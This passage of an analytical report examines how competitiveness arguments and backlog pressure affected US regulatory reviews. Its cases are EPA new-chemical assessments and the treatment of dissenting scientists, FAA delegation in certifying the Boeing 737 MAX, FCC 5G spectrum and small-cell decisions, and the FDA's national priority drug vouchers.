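The inspector general concluded that three of the five scientists had suffered retaliation for differing scientific opinions, in breach of the EPA's scientific integrity policy. All three had received lower performance ratings. One scientist's supervisor attributed the lower rating to delays from "differences of opinion", and the agency moved that scientist out of new-chemical work. That scientist's lower rating also violated the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, because the supervisor had shown hostility to the scientist's earlier complaints of harassment.

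A second scientist lost an award along with the higher rating. In May 2020, this scientist had rejected a proposed change, arguing that it would not protect against harm to the fetus. Managers and assessors then met and agreed with the scientist. Even so, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the senior science adviser suggested letting the scientist write up the assessment to "build the record" of the scientist's performance.

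For the other two scientists, the investigators accepted that the agency would have acted the same way without the dissent. One scientist's supervisor, for example, had criticised the scientist's writing before withholding a promotion, but had also helped to strengthen the scientist's argument to the company. Retaliation was not proven in either case, but these are the two scientists whose conclusions managers changed after the inherited case and the threatened "fight".

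### What happened to the scientific allegations

The five reports deal with careers and do not settle whether the final assessments were wrong. The inspector general was to address that question separately, but the expected publication date kept slipping. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reported in 2023 that PEER expected reports that autumn on its clients' allegations. In September 2024 PEER was still expecting a series of reports on the substance of the complaints "in the near future", and PEER's *Updates on Investigations into EPA's New Chemicals Program* lists them as yet to come.

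An audit in August 2023, prompted by other people's complaints, did examine the programme's record-keeping and quality checks. PEER's *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) quotes the audit as concluding that the EPA lacked "reasonable assurance" that its reviews properly addressed health risks. PEER also cites the audit's figure that the EPA had reviewed 3,830 new chemicals without barring one. The number of bans is a poor measure of how strict the reviews were, because the EPA usually controls a risky chemical through an agreed order that restricts its use.

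ProPublica found that, before the reports came out, the EPA had set up two internal science advisory councils and three career scientists named in the complaints had left. In 2024, the agency blamed the events on the political leadership of the first Trump administration. The scientists replied that pressure from industry had continued under President Biden. Inspector General Sean O'Donnell told lawmakers that his office had not substantiated any direct retaliation after 2020, according to Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds*. That finding supports the agency's position on retaliation, but it does not show whether managers were still changing assessments.

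It is also unknown how common such changes were. Kyla Bennett, PEER's science director, said the chemicals office had 36 human health assessors in 2024 (Borst, 2024, *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews*). If the number was similar in 2020, about one in seven complained. The others may have had no reason to complain, or they may have kept quiet after seeing what happened to colleagues whom managers labelled "problematic". The investigators started from complaints rather than from a random sample of assessments, so they could not estimate how many of the thousands of reviews managers had altered. Outsiders also cannot trace any injuries, because the public reports do not name the chemicals.

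### From a backlog to a race over AI

The inspector general documented pressure to clear a backlog quickly. Witnesses described deadlines, weekly status meetings and angry companies, but there is no visible sign that anyone argued America was losing to a rival. Industry groups did complain, as Borst noted in 2024, that the backlog hindered innovation and slowed technologies such as semiconductors and electric vehicles. That complaint is close to a competitiveness argument, but it doesn't depend on competition from other countries.

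By September 2025, the EPA was making the competitiveness argument itself. After a White House meeting with leaders of the AI and data-centre industries, the agency announced that it would prioritise reviews of new chemicals for data-centre projects and their components, starting with submissions from 29 September. EPA (2025) lists the eligible uses. The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the government wanted to make America "the artificial intelligence capital of the world" (Bloomberg Government, *Chemicals for AI, Data Centers to Get Speedier EPA Reviews*, 2025).

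According to Jones Day's *EPA Prioritizes TSCA Review of New Chemicals Used in Data Centers* (2025), a company seeking priority review has to show that somebody has taken "concrete steps" to plan a project and that the company has a "tangible relationship" with one of the planners. Neither condition concerns how dangerous the chemical is or how well anyone has tested it, so even a hazardous coolant can go to the front of the queue.

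On paper, this is a mild measure, because it changes the order of review but keeps the legal standard and the 90-day limit. Administrations of both parties have set such priorities. Inside EPA's *EPA Prioritizes Data Center-Related New Chemicals For TSCA Review* (2025) reports that the Biden administration gave priority to battery components and alternatives to fossil fuels. The risk is at the front of the queue, where a delay to a project that the White House is watching will attract more complaints than an ordinary one. With the same number of assessors, time spent on priority reviews also makes other companies wait longer. The "hair-on-fire" cases suggest how managers might respond. An investigator would need to compare draft and final assessments to find out whether those in the priority lane list fewer hazards.

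The industry has taken a broader version of the argument to Congress, where supporters of faster review sought to amend the 2016 law in 2025 and 2026. The American Chemistry Council, the main US chemical lobby, says slow reviews lead companies to introduce new chemistry in other countries first. Its complaint about delay is well founded. In 2023 one of its vice-presidents said 91 per cent of new-chemical reviews were in the backlog, which is consistent with GAO's finding on missed deadlines.

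It is harder to tell how much chemical work leaves the US because of review. A comparison like Wardell's for the drug lag would help, but it would have to account for other reasons to launch abroad. For example, a company may launch a chip-making chemical in Asia simply because the chip factories are there.

The delay also has causes that a lower standard would not fix. GAO largely sided with manufacturers in January 2025, blaming the lack of a standard review process, while the EPA blamed shortages of staff and money. As of February 2026, the division had not adopted the systematic management process that GAO recommended. Better guidance on choosing analogues, for example, could shorten arguments without weakening the resulting findings.

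The agency has meanwhile tried to speed up its reviews of chemicals already on the market, which are separate from its reviews of new ones. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) describes an internal training video, which PEER released in June 2026, in which officials explain a streamlined approach to about 80 staff. PEER fears that this approach will skip necessary precautions. These reviews were long overdue as well, so the agency's motive is again at least partly to clear a backlog.

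### How Boeing came to approve its own designs

EPA staff still examined chemicals themselves, whereas the FAA delegates much of the work of examining aircraft to the manufacturer. *Regulatory lessons from accidents due to institutional failures* (Gotcheva and Ylönen, 2021), a study for Finland's nuclear regulator, traces this delegation to the 1940s, when the FAA's predecessor began appointing private individuals to perform some of its checks. US law allows delegation because the agency could never inspect everything in an industry with more than 200,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers.

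The FAA created the current system, called Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005 and completed it in 2009. A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check, on the FAA's behalf, that its designs meet the rules. Boeing's unit had nearly 1,500 people, most of whom also did ordinary company work. The same engineer could help design a part and then approve it for the government. One manufacturer made about 90 per cent of the approval decisions on its own aircraft. By the time the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, it had delegated all 91 of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing's unit.

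This delegation moves the decision away from the agency's expert staff, but it began as a response to workload and cost rather than to foreign rivals. It also has a technical justification, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any government inspector could, and generations of safe airliners had been certified under some version of the system.

The weak point was the FAA's supervision of the work it delegated. In October 2015, while Boeing was developing the MAX, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA was concentrating on individual engineering products and low-risk areas. The FAA also lacked a thorough method for estimating how many staff it needed to oversee companies like Boeing. Gotcheva and Ylönen conclude that the agency had long delegated work without following up closely.

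### The 737 MAX and the Airbus A320neo

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned much less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from the A320 family. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but that would have taken years longer, so it put new engines on the 737 instead.

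The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilot and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure to hold down costs and keep to its schedule. One selling point of the 737 MAX was that pilots of older 737s would need little extra training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required time in a simulator. Employees therefore had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. In 2013, they discussed describing it as part of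 an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and training.

Boeing's calculations assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. In an early simulator test, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that they told the agency. It also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including a dispute about how well the MAX's rudder cables could survive an engine breaking apart.

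The Transportation Department's inspector general reached the narrower conclusion in February 2021 that the FAA's engineers had not fully understood MCAS when they certified the aircraft, partly because Boeing presented it as a limited change to an older system. The engineers first saw Boeing's detailed safety analysis of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. On this account, the FAA accepted weaker evidence without deciding to, because the people examining the evidence did not send it the most important parts.

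An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged delegation more favorably. It found in January 2020 that the certification system was sound in general and that treating the MAX as an entirely new design would not necessarily have made it safer. The committee's members had close ties to aviation, whereas the Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report. The committee also assessed a whole system that had produced many safe aircraft, while the House staff examined that system's worst failure. Gotcheva and Ylönen likewise chose to study two disasters, the MAX and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, so their work can't show how typical such failures are.

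Competition from Airbus, a foreign rival, put pressure on Boeing rather than directly on the FAA. Because Boeing's employees were doing much of the review, the company's commercial worries could affect it without a government official making a competitiveness argument to the FAA.

### Congress widens delegation, then narrows it

Congress also made the national competitiveness argument in the FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018. The law's aims for certification included shorter delays, full use of delegation, and continued American leadership in international aviation. It directed the FAA to let approved company units carry out all the functions the agency had assigned to them, unless the agency later found a safety reason for limits.

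President Trump signed the act 24 days before the Lion Air crash and 19 months after the FAA certified the MAX, so it can't have caused the approval. But it does show that Congress was still responding to a competitiveness argument for more delegation three years after an official watchdog warned that the FAA was supervising delegation poorly.

Congress changed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must examine certain critical design features itself before delegating their certification. The law also extended aviation's whistleblower protections to manufacturers' staff. But it kept delegation because the FAA still lacked the staff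 to do the work alone.

Congress has since relaxed part of the 2020 law, which required new aircraft to have a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

In September 2025, the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing some of the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, which confirm that each finished plane matches the approved design. FAA inspectors had issued all of these certificates since 2019, and the company and the agency now alternate weeks. The change came less than two years after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA said its inspectors could now spend more time on the production line, which is an argument about the best use of staff. If they do, they may catch more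 faults there than they would by signing certificates at the end.

### Safeguards that came late

The EPA finalised the disputed peanut-oil assessment in February 2021, and the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Most of the safeguards in the two cases acted after those decisions, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | New chemicals | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent procedure | Guidance in October 2020 | Managers overruled specialists in some cases |
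| Whistleblower law | Findings in September 2024 | Wider protection from December 2020 |
| Inspector general | Reports in 2023 and 2024 | Warning in 2015, reports in 2020 and 2021 |
| Legislature | More work without more staff in 2016 | Inquiry and reform law in 2020 |

The clearest missed opportunity was an earlier dissent procedure at the EPA. The agency's scientific integrity policy had protected dissenters since 2012, but it set out no procedure for disagreements between an assessor and a manager about a study. Guidance issued in October 2020 defined a differing scientific opinion and offered ways to resolve one, but by then most of the damage to the scientists' careers had begun. One supervisor noted that the guidance did not exist when the disputed rating was decided, and admitted that clear instructions might have changed the rating. This suggests that an earlier procedure could have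 prevented some of the retaliation with very little effort. It would not necessarily have saved the scientists' findings, because the guidance gave them no veto.

Whistleblower law protected the scientists' jobs better than their privacy. The day after PEER sent the complaint to the head of the chemicals office, the EPA's deputy scientific integrity official for that office forwarded it to everyone it mentioned, without removing the complainants' names. Her email said the complainants were entitled to whistleblower protection. The penalties for supervisors were also modest. If an inspector general finds a breach of the Whistleblower Protection Act, the agency's head must propose suspending the supervisor for at least three days. It is unclear whether this rule applies when a supervisor breaks only the scientific integrity policy, as happened in two of the three cases. Many of the managers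 had already left by September 2024.

Inspectors general produced the best evidence in both cases, but they could only recommend changes, so their findings could protect the public only if someone with the power to act on them chose to. According to PEER, in a separate dispute over scientific integrity, the EPA disagreed with all five of its inspector general's recommendations. The 2015 warning about Boeing came early enough to act on, but the FAA did not correct the weaknesses before it certified the MAX.

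Europe's aviation agency approved the MAX 13 working days after the FAA did. Like other foreign regulators, it normally relied heavily on American certification. After the second crash, China, Europe and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the European agency carried out its own review before letting it fly again. Relying on another regulator's review saves effort, but it also means that every regulator can miss the same fault.

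The EPA's watchdog has become less secure. President Trump dismissed O'Donnell in January 2025, along with inspectors general at many other agencies. A deputy was still doing the job in March 2026, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The office had been trying since 2022 to agree on new rules for sharing information with the EPA's scientific integrity programme, which handles complaints of political interference in the agency's science. Those talks were on hold while the agency reorganised. The reorganisation moved the programme's leadership into the office of the EPA's politically appointed administrator.

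## Public dockets and court rulings: telecom licensing and the race to 5G

Investigators had to search internal emails to learn how EPA managers treated their scientists. At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio services in the United States, much of the argument takes place in public. For each proposed rule, the FCC opens a docket where companies, other agencies and citizens file evidence and objections. The FCC must respond to significant objections, and opponents can sue if it doesn't. The docket shows which warnings the commissioners had received when they voted, though not what engineers told them in private.

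### What the FCC examines

Most of the FCC's technical review concerns interference. Every transmitter leaks some power outside its assigned frequencies, so the FCC limits how much power a service may use in its own band and how much may spill into others. Very strict limits would leave useful frequencies idle, so the FCC allows some interference and has to decide how much is harmful. It also limits people's exposure to radio energy, and it has long required companies to check whether some new masts would damage the environment or historic sites.

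The fifth generation of mobile networks, 5G, put pressure on all these reviews because it needed hundreds of thousands of small transmitters and new frequencies, some of them close to those of sensitive users. In September 2018, the FCC issued an order limiting the fees and delays that cities could impose on those transmitters, in which it said it was committed to helping the United States win the global race to 5G. President Trump called it "a race America must win" at an event with the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, in April 2019. The FCC was making the competitiveness argument itself, without waiting for industry or Congress to raise it.

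### Weather satellites and the 24 GHz band

Water vapour gives off faint radio waves, most strongly near 22.2 GHz. Weather satellites measure them slightly to one side of that peak, near 23.8 GHz, because the signal there depends mainly on how much vapour the air holds and much less on how high the vapour is. Forecasters can't switch to a more convenient frequency, because the physics of the water molecule determines where the signal is. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, losing this measurement would weaken the whole observing system because forecasters combine it with others.

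Water vapour's natural signal is so weak that the sensors are easily disturbed, as the FCC acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024). A sensor measures the total power it receives and can't distinguish vapour's signal from a phone mast's, so leakage from a mast can make the air look wetter than it is. David Lubar, an engineer who testified to Congress in 2021, said rules must account for how much more sensitive these instruments are than smartphones (Western States Water Council (2021)).

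In March 2019, the FCC began auctioning 5G licences for frequencies from 24.25 GHz upwards, just above the sensors' reserved band of 23.6 to 24 GHz. It set the leakage limit at −13 dBm per megahertz. Each drop of 10 decibels means a tenth of the power. Since dBm is relative to a milliwatt and dBW is relative to a watt, −13 dBm equals −43 dBW. Allowing that much power in each of 200 megahertz adds 23 decibels, for a total of −20 dBW per 200 megahertz. The FCC's *Emission Limits for the 24.25-27.5 GHz Band* (2021) gives the same conversion.

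The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency, wanted a limit between −40 and −50 dBW, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). That is 100 to 1,000 times stricter. The table compares both positions with the limits that governments later agreed for base stations.

| Limit | dBW per 200 MHz | Milliwatts | Times stricter than the FCC's |
|---|---|---|---|
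| FCC, 2019 | −20 | 10 | 1 |
| International, until September 2027 | −33 | 0.5 | 20 |
| International, for later stations | −39 | 0.13 | 79 |
| NOAA's range | −40 to −50 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |

Two weeks before the auction, NASA's administrator and the commerce secretary, whose department includes NOAA, asked the FCC to postpone it. Pai refused. In May, NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, told the House Science Committee that NOAA and NASA expected to lose about 77 per cent of the data from the satellites' passive microwave sounders under the FCC's limit (Physics Today's *NOAA warns of threat to weather forecasts from 5G spectrum*). He said this could reduce forecasting skill by up to 30 per cent, to roughly its 1980 level.

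The wireless industry replied that the analysis relied on a sensor the government had cancelled years earlier. Pai said it did not account for how 5G antennas focus their beams on users instead of radiating in all directions. NOAA stood by its work. The two sides could differ so widely because a satellite picks up the combined leakage of every transmitter in a large area, and nobody knew how many companies would build or where their beams would point. Real equipment may also leak less than the legal limit allows. NOAA's forecast estimate is weaker than its data-loss estimate because it also depends on assumptions about how forecasters would cope with the loss.

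Experts from NOAA, NASA and the FCC had been studying the problem since 2017 without reaching agreement. GAO reported in July 2021 that the agencies lacked clear procedures for settling such disputes. The FCC had kept its general limit, without lowering any existing limit for 24 GHz, and had gone ahead with the auction even though two scientific agencies said the evidence was against doing so.

Governments agreed on the international limits at the 2019 world radio conference, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, holds every few years. The final limit is almost as strict as the looser end of NOAA's range, but stations already in use by September 2027 may keep the earlier, looser limit. The World Meteorological Organization said it was still concerned. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal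 government's use of radio, later urged the FCC to adopt the conference limits, and the FCC did so in late 2024.

Carriers have built comparatively little at 24 GHz, so nobody has tested the forecast of lost data. The episode also shows why regulators should settle a limit before an auction. In a similar dispute near 37 GHz in 2025, a carrier objected that tighter limits would upset the "investment-backed expectations" of companies that had bid in good faith (Communications Daily, *Wireless Industry Opposes Tighter Emissions Limits for High-Band Operations*, 2025).

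### Aircraft altimeters and GPS

The next dispute involved frequencies that carriers did use heavily. In 2020, the FCC opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, the lower part of the C-band, to 5G. Radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground, work between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. The FCC considered the 220-megahertz gap sufficient, but some older altimeters pick up strong signals from well outside their band. An aviation standards body warned of this in October 2020, after the FCC's decision but before carriers bid about $81 billion for the licences.

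As the launch approached in late 2021, the FAA restricted landings that relied on altimeters in poor visibility. AT&T and Verizon postponed their launch twice and then accepted limits near airports, while airlines fitted filters or new altimeters. In March 2023, four carriers filed voluntary limits with the FCC, and the other licence holders later joined them. These commitments run until January 2028.

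By early 2023, the FAA had received more than 420 reports of altimeter faults near 5G transmitters. It traced most of them to other causes but couldn't rule out 5G in about 100. Nobody has attributed a crash to 5G, and the FCC now says 5G and altimeters have coexisted successfully. But carriers and airlines changed their equipment and operations, so this record can't show that the original rules would have been enough.

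The public also gained a good deal. In *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), the FCC reports that mobile download speeds rose from an average of 25–50 megabits per second in 2020 to a median above 200 in spring 2026, and it partly credits these frequencies. A long delay would have had a real downside, but an earlier agreement with the FAA might have avoided much of the disruption without it.

In April 2020, the FCC voted unanimously to let the company Ligado build a ground network on frequencies near those of GPS, over objections from the Defense Department and other agencies. Supporters included Attorney General William Barr, who argued that the frequencies would help the country deploy 5G quickly. The FCC cut the permitted power to about 10 watts, required an empty band between Ligado's frequencies and those of GPS, and made the company responsible for fixing or replacing affected government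 equipment.

The Defense Department and the FCC disagreed partly about what counts as harm. The Defense Department wanted to limit how far Ligado could weaken a receiver's signal relative to background noise, whether or not the receiver's position reading got worse. The FCC preferred to look for actual errors in performance. The Defense Department's test gives warning before anything fails, but it can also block a service that would have harmed nobody.

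Congress ordered a review by the National Academies, which reported in September 2022 that neither side's approach dealt with the risk effectively. Most ordinary GPS receivers, including those in phones and certified aircraft, would be safe, but some high-precision ones would not. Even under the FCC's conditions, terminals for the Iridium satellite phone network could suffer harmful interference up to 732 metres from a Ligado device. The committee doubted that the FCC's remedies were practical for military equipment. Ligado shelved its planned trial the month the review came out and filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, so nobody measured the interference from a full network.

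### What the courts decided

In March 2018, the FCC exempted most small 5G transmitters, known as small cells, from environmental and historic-preservation review. Native American tribes and others sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the exemption in *United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians in Oklahoma v. FCC* (2019).

The FCC's order also covered new structures up to 50 feet tall, and taller ones beside other tall structures, although the FCC had compared small cells to pizza boxes and Wi-Fi routers and said they would "leave little to no environmental footprint". The FCC expected that the country might need 800,000 small cells by 2026. If one in five needed a new structure, as one company estimated, that would mean 160,000 new structures. The FCC had already excused most antennas on existing structures from individual review, so the order mainly removed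 checks on the sites most likely to cause trouble.

The FCC argued that review rarely found a problem, since only 0.3 or 0.4 per cent of requests to tribes led to a finding of actual or possible harm. The court replied that this could still mean 3,200 sites. That figure is probably too high, because it counts all 800,000 small cells, including many that would never have needed individual review. The same rate applied to the 160,000 new structures gives 640. The court's stronger point was that companies often moved or redesigned a mast after a tribe raised a concern, and officials then recorded no harm. A low rate of recorded harm could therefore be a sign that the review worked.

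The court held that the FCC had not justified the exemption. It did not decide whether preservation and environmental law require review of small cells, and it left the FCC free to try again with better reasons. It upheld the rest of the order, which cut the tribes' time to respond from 60 days to 45 and confirmed that companies need not pay them an upfront fee. It also found that the FCC had consulted the tribes adequately. One person quoted in Next TV's *Court Vacates FCC Dereg of Cell Tower-Site Reviews* took the ruling to mean that the FCC "cannot just scream '5G'". That is a fair reading, though the judges never said that speeding up 5G was an improper aim.

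Two years later, the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021) dealt with limits on human exposure to radio energy. The FCC set these limits in 1996 to prevent heating of body tissue. In 2013, it asked whether they were still adequate, and in 2019 it closed the inquiry without changing them. The FCC relied mainly on FDA statements that the scientific evidence didn't show harm below the limits.

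The court found this inadequate, by two votes to one, because the FDA had given its conclusion without explaining how it assessed the studies in the docket. One agency may rely on another's expertise, but it can't adopt an unexplained conclusion as its own reasoning. The court told the FCC to explain why the limits protect against harm other than cancer, and to address children, long-term exposure and newer technology. The FCC also had to address environmental effects, because it had ignored an Interior Department letter about how radiation from masts affects migratory birds.

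The majority did not find that phones or masts are dangerous, writing that "we take no position in the scientific debate". It accepted the FCC's explanation on cancer and rejected the claim that the FCC owed a new environmental assessment. The 1996 limits stayed in force. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in part, argued that the studies were tentative and that the FCC could reasonably trust the agency with the medical expertise. She noted that one research summary in the docket listed 31 human studies that found no significant effect on behaviour and 20 that found one, including at least four that found an improvement.

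The case shows what a court can demand when a regulator dismisses technical evidence, whatever the regulator's motive. It isn't evidence that the race to 5G weakened the limits, because the majority opinion mentions no competitiveness argument.

### Satellites and the upper C-band, 2025–2026

The FCC has used the competitiveness argument more openly in recent decisions. In April 2026, it replaced power limits from the late 1990s that protected geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, from interference by satellites in lower orbits. SpaceX, whose Starlink network uses low orbits, had petitioned for the change. In *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), the commission wrote that its action would "promote American leadership at a time of increasing global competition" and cited a think tank's warning about a Chinese broadband network in space.

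Under the old limits, Starlink initially had to serve each area with one satellite at a time on a given frequency. It could now use as many as eight. Instead of meeting those limits, a low-orbit operator must show that it won't reduce the data carried by a typical geostationary link by more than 3 per cent, or make the link unavailable for more than an extra 0.1 per cent of the time (nearly nine hours a year). Separate limits protect links that can't adapt their data rate to interference. The FCC expects more than $2 billion in benefits, especially for rural households with few other ways to get fast internet.

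Much of the evidence came from SpaceX, which ran tests lasting months in five countries. In one test, eight satellites transmitting together reduced the data carried by a geostationary link by less than about 0.7 per cent, well within the new limit. Rivals pointed out that the tests covered only one of the two main bands and were too short to capture a full year's rain, which also weakens signals. SpaceX had also tested dishes at the centre of a geostationary satellite's beam, where reception is strongest.

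DIRECTV, a satellite television company, asked the FCC to run independent tests. The FCC declined, saying they would be "time-consuming and burdensome on limited Commission resources" and might not change the result. It also noted that no opponent had submitted measurements of its own, although SES and Eutelsat could have used their own satellites in lower orbits. This answers the rivals well but the public less well, because the only field measurements came from the company that stood to gain. Drug companies also run their own trials, but FDA inspectors check the trial sites.

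There is a sound technical case for the change. Satellite technology has improved greatly since the 1990s, governments adopted the same 3 per cent test for some higher frequencies in 2019, and several opponents agreed that part of the old regime was too strict. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) described the old limits as "a precautionary approach". But Viasat and SES argued that the change would expose their customers to interference and discourage investment. The FCC also declined to limit the combined effect of several networks. If three networks each used their full 3 per cent, a geostationary link could lose about 9 per cent of its data.

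The FCC also wants to license satellites faster. In October 2025, it proposed replacing its satellite rules with a licensing "assembly line", with simpler applications and a presumption in favour of approving those that meet set criteria. This could save months on routine satellites without reducing scrutiny. But when evidence about an unusual satellite is missing, the presumption would shift some of the burden of providing it to rivals, astronomers and others who might object, much as lenient authorization does in De Chiara and Manna's model.

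In July 2026, the FCC decided to auction another 160 megahertz of the C-band, from 3.98 to 4.14 GHz. Congress had ordered it to auction at least 100 megahertz by July 2027. The FCC wrote that the United States must keep its "pole position", and that the lack of new auctions had left the country "ill-prepared to address tomorrow's economic and geopolitical competition". Carriers also stressed 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and demand from AI. Some users of the band's satellite services, which carry television programmes to broadcasters, asked the FCC to auction only 100 megahertz.

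The auction will shrink the gap between mobile signals and altimeters from 220 megahertz to 60, so the FCC and the FAA planned the change together. An accompanying FAA rule (2026) requires all radio altimeters to meet new standards for tolerating these signals. The retrofit deadlines are in December 2030 and October 2034, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026), and the companies that win licences must help eligible aircraft owners pay. The FAA cited limits on signal power and tower height when it endorsed the plan (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July*).

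The wireless lobby group CTIA (2026) supported a coordinated timetable but pressed for full-power service soon. Vertical Aviation International, in *FCC builds on lessons learned with adoption of Upper C-band auction plan*, welcomed an approach more coordinated than the first rollout. In this case, the FCC used a strong competitiveness argument and still dealt with the safety problem before selling the licences.

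### Which objections had force

Agencies that could act on their own did better than those that could only object. The FAA could restrict landings, which would have disrupted air travel and embarrassed the wireless carriers, so the carriers had a reason to negotiate. NOAA had no such power over 5G and had to wait for an international conference. The Defense Department couldn't overturn the Ligado approval, but it had allies in Congress. An agency that objects can also be too cautious, because it doesn't lose anything when frequencies go unused. That is a reason for independent testing when two agencies disagree. The National Academies provided something close to it in the Ligado case, but only after the FCC had voted.

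International rules gave NOAA much of what it wanted at 24 GHz, but they took effect slowly and leave governments some freedom. The ITU's rules let satellites exceed the old power limits over the territory of any country that agrees. The FCC used that freedom instead of waiting for the next conference in 2027. It complained that delaying tactics had stalled the ITU's technical studies, and pointed to a May 2025 meeting where delegates couldn't even agree on a document's title. Waiting for such a body can protect the companies already using a band as much as it protects good science.

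Courts can cancel an FCC decision, and Congress can do the same by passing a law. The appeals court ruled on small cells 16 months after the FCC's order and on exposure limits 20 months after that order, and companies can build a great deal in that time. Judges also defer to the FCC on technical matters and consider only arguments that somebody raised with the agency first. The Natural Resources Defense Council lost one of its claims in the small-cell case because it hadn't raised the argument with the FCC. An agency that answers each serious objection in writing will usually win, even if its experts would have preferred a different answer.

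## Programmes observed as they run: FDA priority vouchers and US reactor licensing

Critics of the FCC could object on the record before it changed its rules, but the FDA announced its fastest drug reviews in a press release in June 2025 and didn't hold a public hearing on them until almost a year later. By then, much of what outsiders knew about the programme came from FDA staff who talked to reporters during the reviews. Outsiders have also been able to watch reactor licensing change since May 2025, when President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed it up.

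### Vouchers for the national interest

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher on 17 June 2025. A company with a voucher would get a decision on its drug in one or two months. *FDA Commissioner Launches Pilot Program To Speed Review of Certain Drugs* (Florence and Turow, 2025) lists four ways to qualify: addressing a health crisis, delivering more innovative cures, meeting an unmet public health need, and making more drugs in the United States "as a national security issue". Affordability later became a fifth. Companies can sell the earlier vouchers that Congress created to reward work on neglected and rare diseases, but each new voucher is tied to a single product.

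FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* is subtitled "Accelerated Drug Review for Companies Supporting U.S. National Interests", so a company's conduct counts as much as its drug. When Makary awarded the second batch of vouchers in November 2025, he said in the FDA announcement that they went to products whose makers had agreed to cut prices, move manufacturing to the United States or address an unmet need.

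Only part of this is a competitiveness argument. Moving production to the United States is mostly about a secure supply of medicines, and lower prices have nothing to do with foreign rivals. The industry's supporters came closer to making a competitiveness argument. John Maraganore, former chief executive of the biotech company Alnylam, called the programme "a positive incentive for US innovation", according to BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory*. The article also noted that the criteria were not directly related to patient benefit.

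### Who votes

Formally, the FDA's drug and biologics centres still decide, according to its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), a staff manual that took effect on 15 January 2026. The usual review team analyses the application and presents its findings and a preliminary recommendation to a council of senior officials one or two weeks before the target date. The commissioner chairs the council but does not vote on whether a drug should pass. The other members vote, and a simple majority decides the council's recommendation. The director of the relevant centre then weighs both recommendations and must explain their own in writing.

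FDA's staff briefing *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026) describes all of these recommendations as non-binding. Council members vote on whether the balance of benefit and risk is favourable, uncertain, unfavourable or impossible to determine, and the review division can nominate experts who also vote. The "goal" is for the head of the reviewing office or division to sign the final decision, though managers above them can override it.

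Seven current or recently departed staff, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a different account. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) reports that senior leaders under Vinay Prasad, the agency's top medical officer, decided on approval by a vote that excluded staff reviewers.

Both accounts may be accurate. The AP story appeared three days after the manual took effect and two weeks before the briefing, so its sources may have been describing how the council worked before the FDA explained the rules to staff. But even under the written rules, a division director who wanted to refuse a drug might have to sign a decision that went against their superiors' recorded vote. The council also advised on which drugs should get vouchers, so some of the officials who picked a product would later judge it, although under the manual a voucher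 has no effect on approval. In one case, Perrone reports, reviewers learned from the drug company GSK that Prasad had already contacted it about a voucher.

Two senior officials, drug centre director George Tidmarsh and principal deputy commissioner Sara Brenner, declined to sign approvals because they doubted that the programme was legal. At the launch, Brenner had promised that the FDA could go faster "without cutting any corners on safety or scientific evaluation" (Applied Clinical Trials, 2025). Signing a drug approval carries legal risk, so officials have a personal reason to be careful. The refusals did not stop the programme, because the FDA could give the signing to someone else, and Prasad's deputy, Mallika Mundkur, took it on.

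### Two weeks for a two-month check

For more than 30 years, FDA staff have normally had 60 days to check that a drug application isn't missing anything essential. Perrone reports that Eli Lilly, which had a voucher for its obesity pill, wanted the check done in one week, and that the company and the agency agreed on two weeks.

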